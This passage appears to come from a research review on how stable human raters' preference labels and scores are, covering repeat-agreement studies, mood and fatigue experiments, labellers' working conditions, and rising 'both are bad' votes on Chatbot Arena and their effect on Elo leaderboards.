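Keswani and colleagues also estimated how hard each repeated pair was for each person from that person's choices on the other pairs. People were less stable on pairs that were hard for them and when they weighed more features. They were also slightly less stable when they took longer to answer, the opposite of what hurried clicking would produce. Haste may still explain some of the instability, since the group that was unstable in every respect answered faster than people who were unstable only on the repeated pairs.

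The researchers looked for gradual change by fitting a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Agreement between a person's models was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time apart). Independent mistakes would reduce agreement equally at every interval, so this is some evidence of changing preferences, or of states that last for days.

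Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been saving effort because of mental fatigue, or may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer would want to discount the later choices if the cause was fatigue and the earlier ones if participants had worked out their priorities, but the choices look the same either way.

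The models predicted choices less accurately for people who were unstable. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model fine-tuned on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the researchers tested the models against the same people's answers, and even a model that always predicted a person's usual answer would be wrong whenever that person gave a different one.

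For the most unstable group, the error also grew as more questions separated the test from the training data. The trend was clear in three of four tests. A constant flip rate would raise the error but not make it keep growing on later questions, so a model trained on these people's early choices was probably becoming outdated. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical medical decisions over at most about two weeks, and comparisons of chatbot answers may be more or less stable.

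### Repeated labels and scores

Absolute verdicts have an additional source of instability, because the rater's standard can move. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked people to label 96 texts as hateful or not and repeated the task two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check gave the same label 74.5% of the time, which converts to a flip rate of 15%. All were German speakers fluent in English, and half the texts came back in the other language, but the switch did not lower agreement.

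Individual raters agreed with their own earlier verdicts between 20.0% and 91.6% of the time. Independent random mistakes can't push agreement below 50%, so they don't explain the rater at 20%. That rater may have adopted a very different standard or confused the two response options, whose order the researchers shuffled.

Two different raters agreed on 64.2% of labels, and instability could explain a good part of their disagreement. If every label had a 15% chance of differing from the rater's usual verdict, the raters' usual verdicts would match on about 79% of texts. Lasting differences between people would then account for about 21 of the 36 points of disagreement, and instability for the other 15. Raters also often disagreed with each other on the texts where they contradicted themselves.

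The majority verdict stayed the same for 88.4% of texts and was much steadier than a typical individual's verdicts, as expected if many individual changes cancel out. The remaining changes don't necessarily indicate a shared shift, since a few raters changing their minds can reverse the majority when the group is almost evenly split.

Raters can change their scores slightly even within a single sitting, without days of new experience between judgements. In Qiu, Hu and colleagues' *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people used a five-point scale to score how similar two AI answers were. Each person saw three pairs again after at least 12 other items, with the two answers' positions swapped. They repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score moved by more than one point. The study tested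 judgements of similarity rather than preference.

### Similar items and the four response types

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in existing datasets, including PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to fulfil various requests. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

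They then examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, and sorted them into four response types.

| Response type | What the rater is doing | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Giving a score without having a real preference | A correct answer about burying a geocache (a treasure-hunt container) scored 89 and 15. | 25 |
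| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A chatbot's agreement to change the subject from slavery scored 90 and 59. | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the answer or misunderstanding the task | A reply that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1. | 4 |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, which may not yet be settled | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85. | 1 |

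Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers leave out non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the task where there are artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

The examples are convincing evidence that some scores are unstable, but the overall rates are harder to interpret. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 71 involved different answers, which a careful rater might well score differently. A robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, with the same similarity threshold, gave an inconsistency rate of 55% instead of 19.9%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. Because they selected the 44 identical cases for their differing scores, those cases can't show how often raters are consistent on exact repeats.

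The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers expected one prompt to score higher. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. The other three pairs of prompts are a better test because the researchers judged the prompts in each pair equivalent, and raters' scores for these differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. But one of two supposedly equivalent requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems scored 15 points lower on average than the other, so many raters may have seen a real difference between them.

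Some of these differences may also reflect changes in how harshly raters score, which can leave their choices between answers unchanged. PRISM raters also saw several models' answers side by side at the start of a conversation. The same answer could score higher beside weak answers than beside strong ones, especially if the rater used the scale mainly to rank the answers on the screen.

The researchers also inferred the response types afterwards, largely from the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes because they could see no plausible basis for a preference. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores. The table is therefore more useful as a set of possible explanations than as an estimate of how common each is.

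### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a PluriHarms prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. If inconsistency makes people more permissive, averaging would not remove the effect.

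However, this analysis measured consistency without using repeats, by comparing how widely a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how widely random selections of that person's scores varied. By this measure, someone who scores every prompt about self-harm near 100 looks more consistent than someone who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for instructions. The link between consistency and high harm scores could partly reflect how consistency was measured.

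The 18.6% figure may combine two counts. In simulations with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. If the simulations covered all 150 PluriHarms prompts, the two counts together would make up the 18.6%, and keeping only the more consistent raters would have changed about 11% of verdicts. Some close verdicts would probably change with any random half of the raters too, so random halves would be the natural comparison.

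Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies, but a few careless raters are unlikely to have caused them all. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases well, and that they depend on wording and content. Brief lapses are still possible, and may be most common on a dull item such as a greeting.

Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that a better statistical model could absorb the noise, for example by giving each rater and item its own reliability. They argue that a single noise scale would treat an uninformative response the same as one that is informative only under a particular wording, and that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction.

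The second point matters more for preference labels, because raters with no real preference may follow a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, rather than choose at random.

### Separating fatigue from weak preference

Repeats alone can't show whether a rater changed their choice because they were tired or because the two answers were close in quality. If position and taste play no part, P(A) in the earlier equation depends only on the rater's consistency multiplied by the quality gap. A rater with normal consistency and a gap of 1.39 logits makes the same choice both times in 68% of repeats, as does a rater with half the normal consistency and a gap of 2.77 logits. Repeats can still serve as routine quality control because they identify unstable labels, whatever the cause.

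To separate the effect of a rater's state from the effect of how close the pairs are, a researcher has to change the rater's state while keeping the pairs comparable. The researcher could randomly assign some pairs to the start of a shift and others to the end, then show each pair again at the same point in a shift on another day. Random assignment would make the pairs about equally close in both groups, so lower agreement at the end of the shift would point to an effect of working time. Swapping the sides on half the repeats would guard against a growing tendency to favor one side, which can raise agreement when the sides stay the same.

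Researchers need repeats at several intervals to tell lasting changes of mind from slips and temporary states. If a rater chooses A on Monday, B on Wednesday and A again on Friday, a slip or a temporary state is more likely than a lasting change. Over many pairs, slips reduce agreement equally at all intervals, while gradual change reduces it more as the interval grows. Comparing repeats within a session with repeats across sessions would also show how much instability appears only between days, although raters may agree with themselves more within a session because they remember their earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues collected both kinds of repeats, but their main measure of stability combines them. Public votes seldom allow this comparison, because a voter who is shown the same two models again has usually asked a different question.

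The main practical obstacle is sample size. If agreement is 68% at the start of a shift and fatigue reduces consistency by a quarter, agreement at the end would be about 61%. A researcher would need about 800 repeated pairs at each point in the shift to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if a few raters supplied most of the pairs.

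## Mood and working conditions: experiments, self-reports and workers' accounts

Repeated pairs can show that a rater's choice is unstable, but not whether mood changed it. To find that out, researchers have to alter people's moods or ask how they feel. Most studies that do this have used essays, lessons and simple online tasks.

### How a mood could change a judgement

The psychologist Norbert Schwarz's feelings-as-information theory holds that people treat their current feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging. A rater irritated by a bad commute may mistake that irritation for a reaction to an ordinary answer. Schwab (2022), in *Faculty and Teacher Emotions in Different Contexts*, describes a similar effect in marking, where people give better grades to legible handwriting, supposedly because easy reading feels pleasant. Warning graders about this influence can reduce it, which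 makes sense if they had mistaken the source of the feeling.

Mood may also change how carefully people read. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) reviews research that links bad moods to poorer working memory and comprehension. Some experiments found that sadness narrows attention, while others found that it widens it.

A bad mood that makes both answers look slightly worse doesn't affect which one a rater chooses, just as a rater's general severity doesn't. Careless reading makes the choice more erratic. A mood that changes what the rater wants from an answer, such as warmth or brevity, is more worrying because raters in the same mood would then favor the same kind of answer.

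### Experiments that changed raters' moods

Schwab summarises two attempts to change graders' moods, which had mixed results. In 1989, Townsend and colleagues showed university students a film to put them in a good or bad mood, then had them grade several short essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. Mood had little effect on the grades. One of the few significant differences was the opposite of what was expected, as students in a bad mood gave the first essay a better grade than students in a good mood did.

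In 2013 Brackett and colleagues had undergraduates and, in a separate run of the experiment, working teachers recall a happy or unhappy experience and then grade one essay on four specific criteria and overall. Among undergraduates, mood affected only the creativity score. Among teachers, happier graders gave higher scores for creativity, for spelling and punctuation, and overall. The undergraduate result is weak, because if the five scores were independent, at least one would show a significant difference by chance 23% of the time. The teachers' result is harder to dismiss, although a grader who likes an essay tends to raise several scores at once.

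Frizell (1993), in *The Effects of Mood on Performance Evaluation*, made people happy or sad with a series of statements about themselves and then showed them a 15-minute video of a teacher at work. Frizell found some evidence that mood affected their evaluations of the teacher, but none that it affected how well they remembered the lesson.

In the film and recall experiments, the induced moods wore off. A brief mood may therefore affect only a few labels at the start of a session. It could distort thousands of labels only if something kept renewing it, and the work itself might do that.

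Schwab tested this idea with 73 student teachers in Germany. Each graded two essays of similar quality, one neatly handwritten and one barely legible, and then reported how angry, bored or pleased they had felt. The neat essay's grade was 0.32 higher on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.61), or about a third of a standard deviation. Anger averaged 2.13 on a four-point scale for the messy essay and 1.55 for the neat one, while boredom barely differed.

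Graders whose anger differed more between the two essays also gave grades that differed more, by 0.76 of a grade for each point of anger. This does not prove that anger lowered the grade, because the student teachers reported their feelings after grading, and a poor opinion of an essay could have caused the anger. The estimated effect of handwriting through anger, 0.44 of a grade, was also larger than the total effect of handwriting. When Schwab put all three emotions into one model, they jointly explained the handwriting effect, but no single emotion made a significant contribution.

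This kind of emotion would not cancel out of a preference label, because only one of the essays provoked it. A rater annoyed by an AI answer's cluttered formatting would judge only that answer more harshly. The developer may even want the label to reflect that reaction, if users would find the formatting just as annoying.

Professional raters' moods and scores are also correlated. *Emotional Bias in Classroom Observations* reports two studies with separate groups of raters, who scored about 5,000 videos of fifth- and sixth-grade classes. The same rater gave higher scores when feeling more positive, even though the raters had passed a certification test and attended regular calibration meetings. Because the comparison is within each rater, differences between cheerful and less cheerful people can't explain the result. But an enjoyable lesson could have improved both the score and the rater's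 mood, so the studies are better evidence that the link exists in trained raters than that mood affects scores.

### Raters who reported their moods

Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, recorded the moods of 600 people doing real labelling work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Before starting, each person chose one of nine cartoons to show their mood. About 74% chose a pleasant mood, 23% an unpleasant one and 3% the neutral one. The researchers assigned 50 people to each of 12 combinations of task and interface. The four tasks were finding a shop's rating on Google Maps, judging the sentiment of a review, reading distorted letters and naming the animal in a picture. The three interfaces were an ordinary web page and two chatbots with different conversational styles.

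Mood made a significant difference to accuracy in only two of the 12 combinations. Both involved finding shop ratings through a chatbot. In one, people in pleasant moods were right 68% of the time and those in unpleasant moods 46%; in the other, the figures were 63% and 43%. These gaps are large, roughly 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, but each unpleasant group probably had only about 11 people, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 comparisons. Even if mood had no effect, two or more of the 12 comparisons would be significant by chance about 12% of the time.

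The web page results are also evidence against a general effect of mood. People in unpleasant moods who looked up shop ratings on an ordinary web page averaged 76%, better than people in pleasant moods who used chatbots. Of the four tasks, judging the sentiment of a review is the closest to preference labelling, and Qiu and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between moods on that task. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes an earlier study that also found no direct link between mood and accuracy, although people in good moods saw more benefit in the work.

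None of these people had their mood assigned at random, which can change the result. *Affect and Creative Performance on Crowdsourcing Platforms* reports three experiments in which making online workers feel happy improved their creative work, while workers who merely reported being happy did worse. Creative work differs from labelling, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a mood questionnaire as if it were an experiment.

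Some researchers look for signs of fatigue in the labels instead of asking raters. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* measured how many times in a row each of its three raters gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, and the trend was clear for two of the raters. Long runs may mean that a rater has stopped thinking, but they also depend on the material. If three labels are equally common and arrive in random order, runs average 1.5. If one label makes up 64% of the batch and the others 18% each, still in random order, runs average 1.9 even when the rater is alert.

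### Choosing raters by mood and fatigue

If mood and fatigue do affect accuracy, a developer could give each item to the rater in the best state to judge it. Mortágua's dissertation at the University of Coimbra in Portugal proposes a system that does this within active learning, a method in which a model selects the items whose labels would most improve it. The system scores every available rater on past accuracy, current mood and recent workload, then sends the item to the rater with the highest score.

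Mortágua tested the system on five public datasets, with tasks such as predicting wine quality and recognising handwritten digits. The raters, their moods and their fatigue were simulated. Each batch had 30 raters with an average accuracy of about 75%. Each one-point change in mood, on a ten-point scale, changed a rater's accuracy by 6%. Fatigue lowered accuracy by either 2% or 4% after 50 labels, and by the same amount again after every 20 more.

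The 6% figure is a cautious adaptation of studies in which people doing tasks such as adding two-digit numbers were about 8% more productive for each extra point of happiness. Mortágua found no measured value for fatigue and so tried two plausible ones.

The system produced 37% more correct labels than choosing raters by past accuracy alone with the milder fatigue setting, and 42% more with the stronger one. The accuracy of the models trained on those labels improved by only about 2.5% and 3.7%. On an easy breast cancer dataset, where the model's accuracy was already above 95%, the system made no real difference.

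These gains come largely from the simulation's assumptions. The system had exact data on each rater's mood and workload, and it used much the same rules that generated the errors. The comparison method also did not account for fatigue, so it could keep sending work to the same few highly accurate raters. A rater who received all 204 items in one simulated work period would incur eight fatigue deductions, totalling 32% at the stronger setting. A simple limit on labels per person might therefore provide much of the benefit without asking raters about their mood. Mortágua recommends a test with real raters. Such a test would also have to account for people who misreport their mood to get more or less work.

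### What is known about working conditions

Strain at work can last months, much longer than the minutes a mood experiment takes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw on books, research and press reports about people who label data for a living. Their sources include a *Time* report from January 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic, and a *Guardian* report from later that year in which Kenyan moderators described lasting psychological harm. Across these accounts, workers describe repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily quotas, insecure contracts, little mental health support and pressure to continue while distressed.

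Most of this evidence concerns content moderation and safety labelling, where workers decide whether material is harmful. Much less is public about people who rank AI answers. Low pay and insecure contracts seem to be common across data work, but someone who compares news summaries may never see anything disturbing.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways strain could still affect preference labels. Vendors may move the same people between safety labelling and ranking, so distress from one job carries over into the other. In that case, a rater's choices should depend on their earlier assignments. Or the ranking work itself may include prompts about suicide, abuse or violence, in which case choices should change within a session as the share of such prompts rises. Public sources rarely report how many people do both jobs or what each person has seen, so outsiders can't check either possibility.

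### The stress hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also hypothesise that raters under sustained strain lean towards answers that offer immediate acknowledgement, unconditional validation and mirrored emotion, a style they call "survival level emotional authenticity". For example, a user might write that their partner has just left. One answer says at once that this is devastating and that the user has every right to feel crushed, and stays with those feelings to the end. Another acknowledges the pain briefly and suggests calling a friend. They would expect strained raters to prefer the first.

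Their reasoning combines feelings-as-information theory with attachment theory, in which distress makes people seek closeness and safety. A rater who needs comfort may prefer a comforting answer even though it was written for someone else. This is plausible, but the direction of the effect is uncertain. Someone who has read distressing messages all day might become numb and prefer short, practical answers, or find emotional language tiresome.

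To test the idea, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare it with the simpler explanation that developers have trained models to be warm in general. They make five predictions.

| Prediction | What researchers should find | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure gradient | Raters prefer unconditional validation more the longer they have worked with distressing content. | Private records of individual raters |
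| Concentration on distress | A model's comforting style is strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest for factual questions. | The model's answers |
| Divergence between models | Models trained with different raters and conditions differ most on distressing prompts. | Answers from several models, and knowledge of their raters' conditions |
| Validation over redirection | Affected models offer much more validation than advice or referrals to people in distress. | The same |
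| Support over refusal | When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, affected models engage supportively more often and give fewer stock refusals. | The same |

Only the exposure gradient concerns raters directly, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that nobody outside a developer can test it. A developer with the records would still have to rule out a change in the mix of tasks. The other four concern what models write, which anyone can measure, but attributing a pattern in the answers to the raters' state requires data about raters or a controlled experiment.

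Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list several rival explanations for emotional differences between models. A company may want an emotionally engaging product. A voice feature may make a model seem warmer, or users may read feelings into its answers. Hidden instructions and later training can also change its tone. More than one explanation could apply to the same model.

Ordinary human taste is another strong alternative to strain as an explanation for a comforting style. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, found in existing preference data that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. Rested raters may like validation too, and would surely want more of it in a reply about grief than in one about tax. A comforting style that appears mainly on distressing prompts would therefore be evidence against uniform warmth, but not much evidence of strain.

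Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study that would collect answers to 200 prompts from three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, to check whether software can reliably measure the comforting style. OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than human raters, judged the newly generated answer pairs used to train Tülu 3, so the pilot could show whether an AI judge passes on such a style, but not where the style originally came from.

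A developer's routine checks could also miss the effect. If strained raters label both the training data and the test data, a reward model that has learned their bias will score well.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim to have direct evidence that a rater's state has altered the preference labels used to train a real model. The mood studies above do not provide it either, because none of them recorded mood alongside choices between AI answers. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning raters to neutral or stressful work, then having everyone compare the same answers to distressing prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest studies of this kind, with ethical review because the material could retraumatise participants.

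Such an experiment would need about 170 independent choices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the 15 points in their worked example, if choices were evenly split to begin with. Detecting a 5-point shift with the same probability would take about 1,600 choices in each group, and more if each person supplied many of them.

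## Time-stamped logs from public voting and annotation campaigns

Mood experiments usually last minutes, while logs of real rating work can cover months and record when raters gave each label. The largest study of such logs uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

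*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses these votes to examine the common complaint that chatbots get worse after release. A company may have changed the model, but users may also have come to expect more. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept only votes on pairs of models that should have stayed the same. Some were dated versions that vendors describe as fixed, and others were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

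### Comparing each pair with itself

Across the whole site, raters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, though the models improved a great deal over that period. If a tie counts as half a win, a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. The raw share of "both are bad" votes is hard to interpret because strong pairs of models kept replacing weak ones.

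Chen and colleagues therefore gave each pair its own baseline:

$$P(\text{both are bad}) = a_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months since 1 May 2023}$$

Here a is how often raters reject both answers from a particular pair, and β is the monthly change within pairs. Suppose raters reject both answers from a weak pair 30% of the time in January and 34% in March, while the figures for a strong pair are 10% and 14%. If the strong pair appears more often in March, the site's overall rejection rate could fall, but β would still be 2 points a month.

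The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average of 17.1%. The standard error allows for events that affect all votes in the same week. Without that allowance it would have been 0.07, so votes from the same week are clearly correlated.

Raters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, so the estimate mostly describes that year. When the researchers estimated each month separately, the share was 6.5 points above its May 2023 level by December and 17.8 points above it by August 2024, an average rise of about 1.2 points a month. The August figure may be a little high because traffic surged in the last week of the log and "both are bad" votes jumped at the same time. Leaving out that week lowers the main estimate to 1.56.

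Most pairs were on the site only briefly, and a typical vote came from a pair that raters judged over about two months. The regression therefore estimates the long-term trend by combining many short, overlapping trends. But the rise also appears without the regression. Raters judged each of fourteen pairs at least 50 times between May and October 2023 and at least 50 times again between February and August 2024. They rejected both answers more often in the later period for every pair, and the average share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

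### Rejections rose while choices held steady

Severity lowers a rater's opinion of both answers equally, so harsher raters should reject both more often, but their choices between the two should change much less. The votes from 2024 fit this prediction well. "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, votes for one of the answers fell by 1.96 points, and ties hardly changed. Among the votes for one answer, which Chen and colleagues call decisive, the stronger model's share showed no measurable trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13).

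A general loss of consistency would have pulled that share towards 50%. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the log, the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points. For a typical pair, a fall of 1.9 points from 66.5% would mean a drop in consistency of about 12%. The data rule out a large loss of consistency in that year but not a small one.

A flat share could also result from two changes that offset each other. Harsher raters stop voting for either answer in some comparisons. If those were mostly close calls, the stronger model should win a larger share of the remaining votes, which could hide a slight loss of consistency. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a higher standard leaves the stronger model's share unchanged only if the lost comparisons resemble the remaining ones.

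The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023. In the first months, it fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, and from December it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below. Few people were voting in those early months, and on a small set of early models, so the initial fall may not mean much. Even so, the claim that choices held steady applies only to late 2023 and 2024.

### Prompts, models and the web page

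Even if raters didn't become harsher, rejections could have risen because people started asking harder questions, vendors changed how they ran a supposedly fixed model, or the site moved a button. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways. The trend was positive every time, between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month, and statistically significant in all but one case. The table shows some of these results. The last column divides the monthly change by the average share.

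| Votes included | Average "both are bad" | Change per month, in points | Change relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unchanged pairs | 17.1% | +1.71 | 10% |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 14.7% | +1.30 | 9% |
| Two dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | 13.0% | +1.41 | 11% |
| Two open-weight models | 23.2% | +2.12 | 9% |
| Two models with stable answer lengths | 11.9% | +1.16 | 10% |
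| Pairs judged over at least six months | 12.4% | +1.10 | 9% |
| Three days around every page change left out | 17.6% | +1.77 | 10% |

In each row, the rise is about a tenth of the average share. Smaller increases mostly occur where raters rejected fewer answers to begin with, so they don't suggest that a particular kind of prompt or model caused the overall trend.

The answer-length test looks for changes in how a vendor runs a model, such as new hidden instructions, which often affect how much it writes. Of the 40 models tested, only eight passed. Answers from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, grew 5.9% longer each month even though its parameters were fixed. The cause could have been new settings or different questions. The trend also appears in the stable models, which is reassuring, but a change can make answers worse without changing their length.

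The web page is an unlikely cause of the trend. Programmers changed its source file 56 times, and eleven of those changes were substantial. On the dates of those eleven changes, the share of "both are bad" votes moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points, the same as on dates without a major change. Comparing votes only within the short periods between changes still gave a trend of 1.03 points a month.

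Changes in the prompts are harder to rule out because the log doesn't include their text. It does record the language, the length and seven yes-or-no tags for difficulty, such as whether the prompt requires domain knowledge. One AI model assigned all the tags afterwards, so their meaning didn't change during the study. When tagging does change, it can look like a change in the prompts. In later data, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from the company that took over the site, shows a sharp fall in prompts tagged as "instruction following", largely because the company had switched to a stricter tagging model.

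Controlling for everything recorded about the prompts and conversations reduces the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. But these controls explain just 2% of the variation in votes within pairs, and they are crude. For example, a request for a simple web page could get the same tags as a request for a working video game. Using a standard method and its usual assumption, Chen and colleagues estimated that unrecorded features of the prompts would need to be 36 times as closely related to the trend as the recorded ones to account for all of it. But that assumption allows prompts to explain less than 3% of the variation. If prompts could explain 10%, unrecorded features as closely related to the trend as the recorded ones would reduce it to 0.98 points. Harder questions could therefore account for a good part of the rise, though probably not all of it.

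### The same raters and the newcomers

The Arena data show signs that the crowd became harsher both because new people had higher standards and because existing voters became stricter. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 rater identifiers that appeared over at least a month, which make up only 6% of the identifiers but account for 29% of the votes. Within the same identifier, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Among votes by the same identifier on the same pair of models, at least a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a wider margin of error because only 11,642 votes qualified.

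Raters who joined later were also harsher from the start. Among first recorded votes, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later that the rater joined. For a given pair, a newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than a newcomer in May 2023. Fatigue from voting can't explain this, because these people had only just started. They may have come to expect more after using AI elsewhere.

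Each identifier comes from a network address, however, and doesn't always correspond to one person. Students in the same university building might share an address, so a change in who votes there would look like a change in one rater. Someone who votes at home and then on a train might count as two people, the second apparently a newcomer. Few returning raters could have been mistaken for newcomers in May 2023, when the log had just begun, but many could have been by August 2024.

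This second problem is probably too small to explain the newcomers' result. Raters with at least ten earlier votes rejected both answers 2.56 points more often than other raters in the same month. Even if every apparent newcomer in August 2024 were one of these experienced raters, that would explain only about 2.6 of the 11.6 points. The problem could explain somewhat more if misidentifying raters also made the measured difference between experienced and inexperienced raters smaller than the true one.

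Chen and colleagues also tested whether seeing a strong model made raters harsher in their next vote. The site chose the models, so raters couldn't control how strong the previous pair was. For each extra 100 rating points of the better model in the previous comparison, the chance of a "both are bad" vote fell by 0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. At the upper end of the 95% interval, a previous model that was 400 rating points stronger, a very large gap, would raise that chance by only about 0.3 percentage points. When the researchers compared each rater only with themselves, the chance fell by 0.25 percentage points, so raters were slightly milder after seeing a strong model.

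This is good evidence against a strong contrast effect between one vote and the next. It is weaker evidence against contrast within a few minutes, because the researchers describe no limit on the time between the two votes. A slower change in expectations fits the results better, but the results can't show that better models caused it. The average rating of the models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well. The votes also don't show whether raters wanted better answers or had become better at spotting mistakes.

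### Removing the shift with other models' votes

If raters become harsher on all models at once, the change in votes on some models should predict the change for the others. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes using only pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this change from the share in the model's own pairs. For example, if the share rose by 6 points between February and June in the other pairs and by 7 points in the model's own pairs, 1 point would remain.

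Before this correction, the share of "both are bad" votes on each model's own pairs rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the 18 models. A company watching any of those 17 could have concluded that its model was getting worse. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Chance alone would typically produce about one significant change among 18 models, so a few models may have had smaller changes of their own.

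The test shows that nearly all of the change was shared across models, but it doesn't identify the cause. If everyone had begun asking harder questions, rejections would also have risen for all models, and the same subtraction would have removed the rise. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether one model has deteriorated, because the correction works for either cause.

### Ratings that count a rejection as half a win

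The shift can still affect a leaderboard, depending on how the leaderboard treats votes without a winner. Leaderboards often report Bradley–Terry scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the early Chatbot Arena method, which treated a tie as halfway between a win and a loss. Chen and colleagues counted "both are bad" the same way in their ratings, as did *RSI Arena* (2026) and *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people compare video games made by AI. *CoArena* (2026) records "both unacceptable" separately because it is a statement about quality, but still enters it into the ratings as a tie.

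The following illustration shows what this rule does when raters become harsher. If d is the share of decisive votes and the stronger model wins 66.7% of them, its score and its lead in Elo points are

$$\text{score} = 0.667d + 0.5(1 - d) \qquad \text{lead} = 400\log_{10}\frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}}$$

With 64% decisive votes, the score is 0.607 and the lead is about 75 points. If decisive votes fall to 50%, the score is 0.584 and the lead shrinks to about 59 points, even though the raters who still pick an answer have the same preferences as before. That fall of 14 percentage points is close to what the 2024 trend implies. The month-by-month estimates suggest a smaller fall of about 11 percentage points, which would leave a lead of 62 points. If the leaderboard ignored votes without a winner, the lead would be 121 points in all three cases.

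This rule is unlikely to change the order of the models much, because it shrinks all the leads together. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the ratings from decisive votes alone, the correlation with the original ratings was 0.999. But comparing leads from different dates can be misleading. A company whose model led a rival by 75 points in January and 59 in August might wrongly conclude that the rival was catching up.

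LMArena's charts of ratings over time fix Mixtral 8x7B's score at 1,114 and measure other models against it. This does not prevent changes in voting habits from shifting the other models' ratings. If voters reject both answers more often, and each rejection counts as half a win for each model, a model that was 75 points above Mixtral will appear to drop towards it.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* also discusses models that, like the one by Afsharrad and colleagues, make ties more likely as two answers' scores get closer. This makes sense for two equally good answers, but raters can reject two bad answers even when one is clearly worse. A sudden rise in rejections could therefore still be mistaken for a narrowing gap between the scores.

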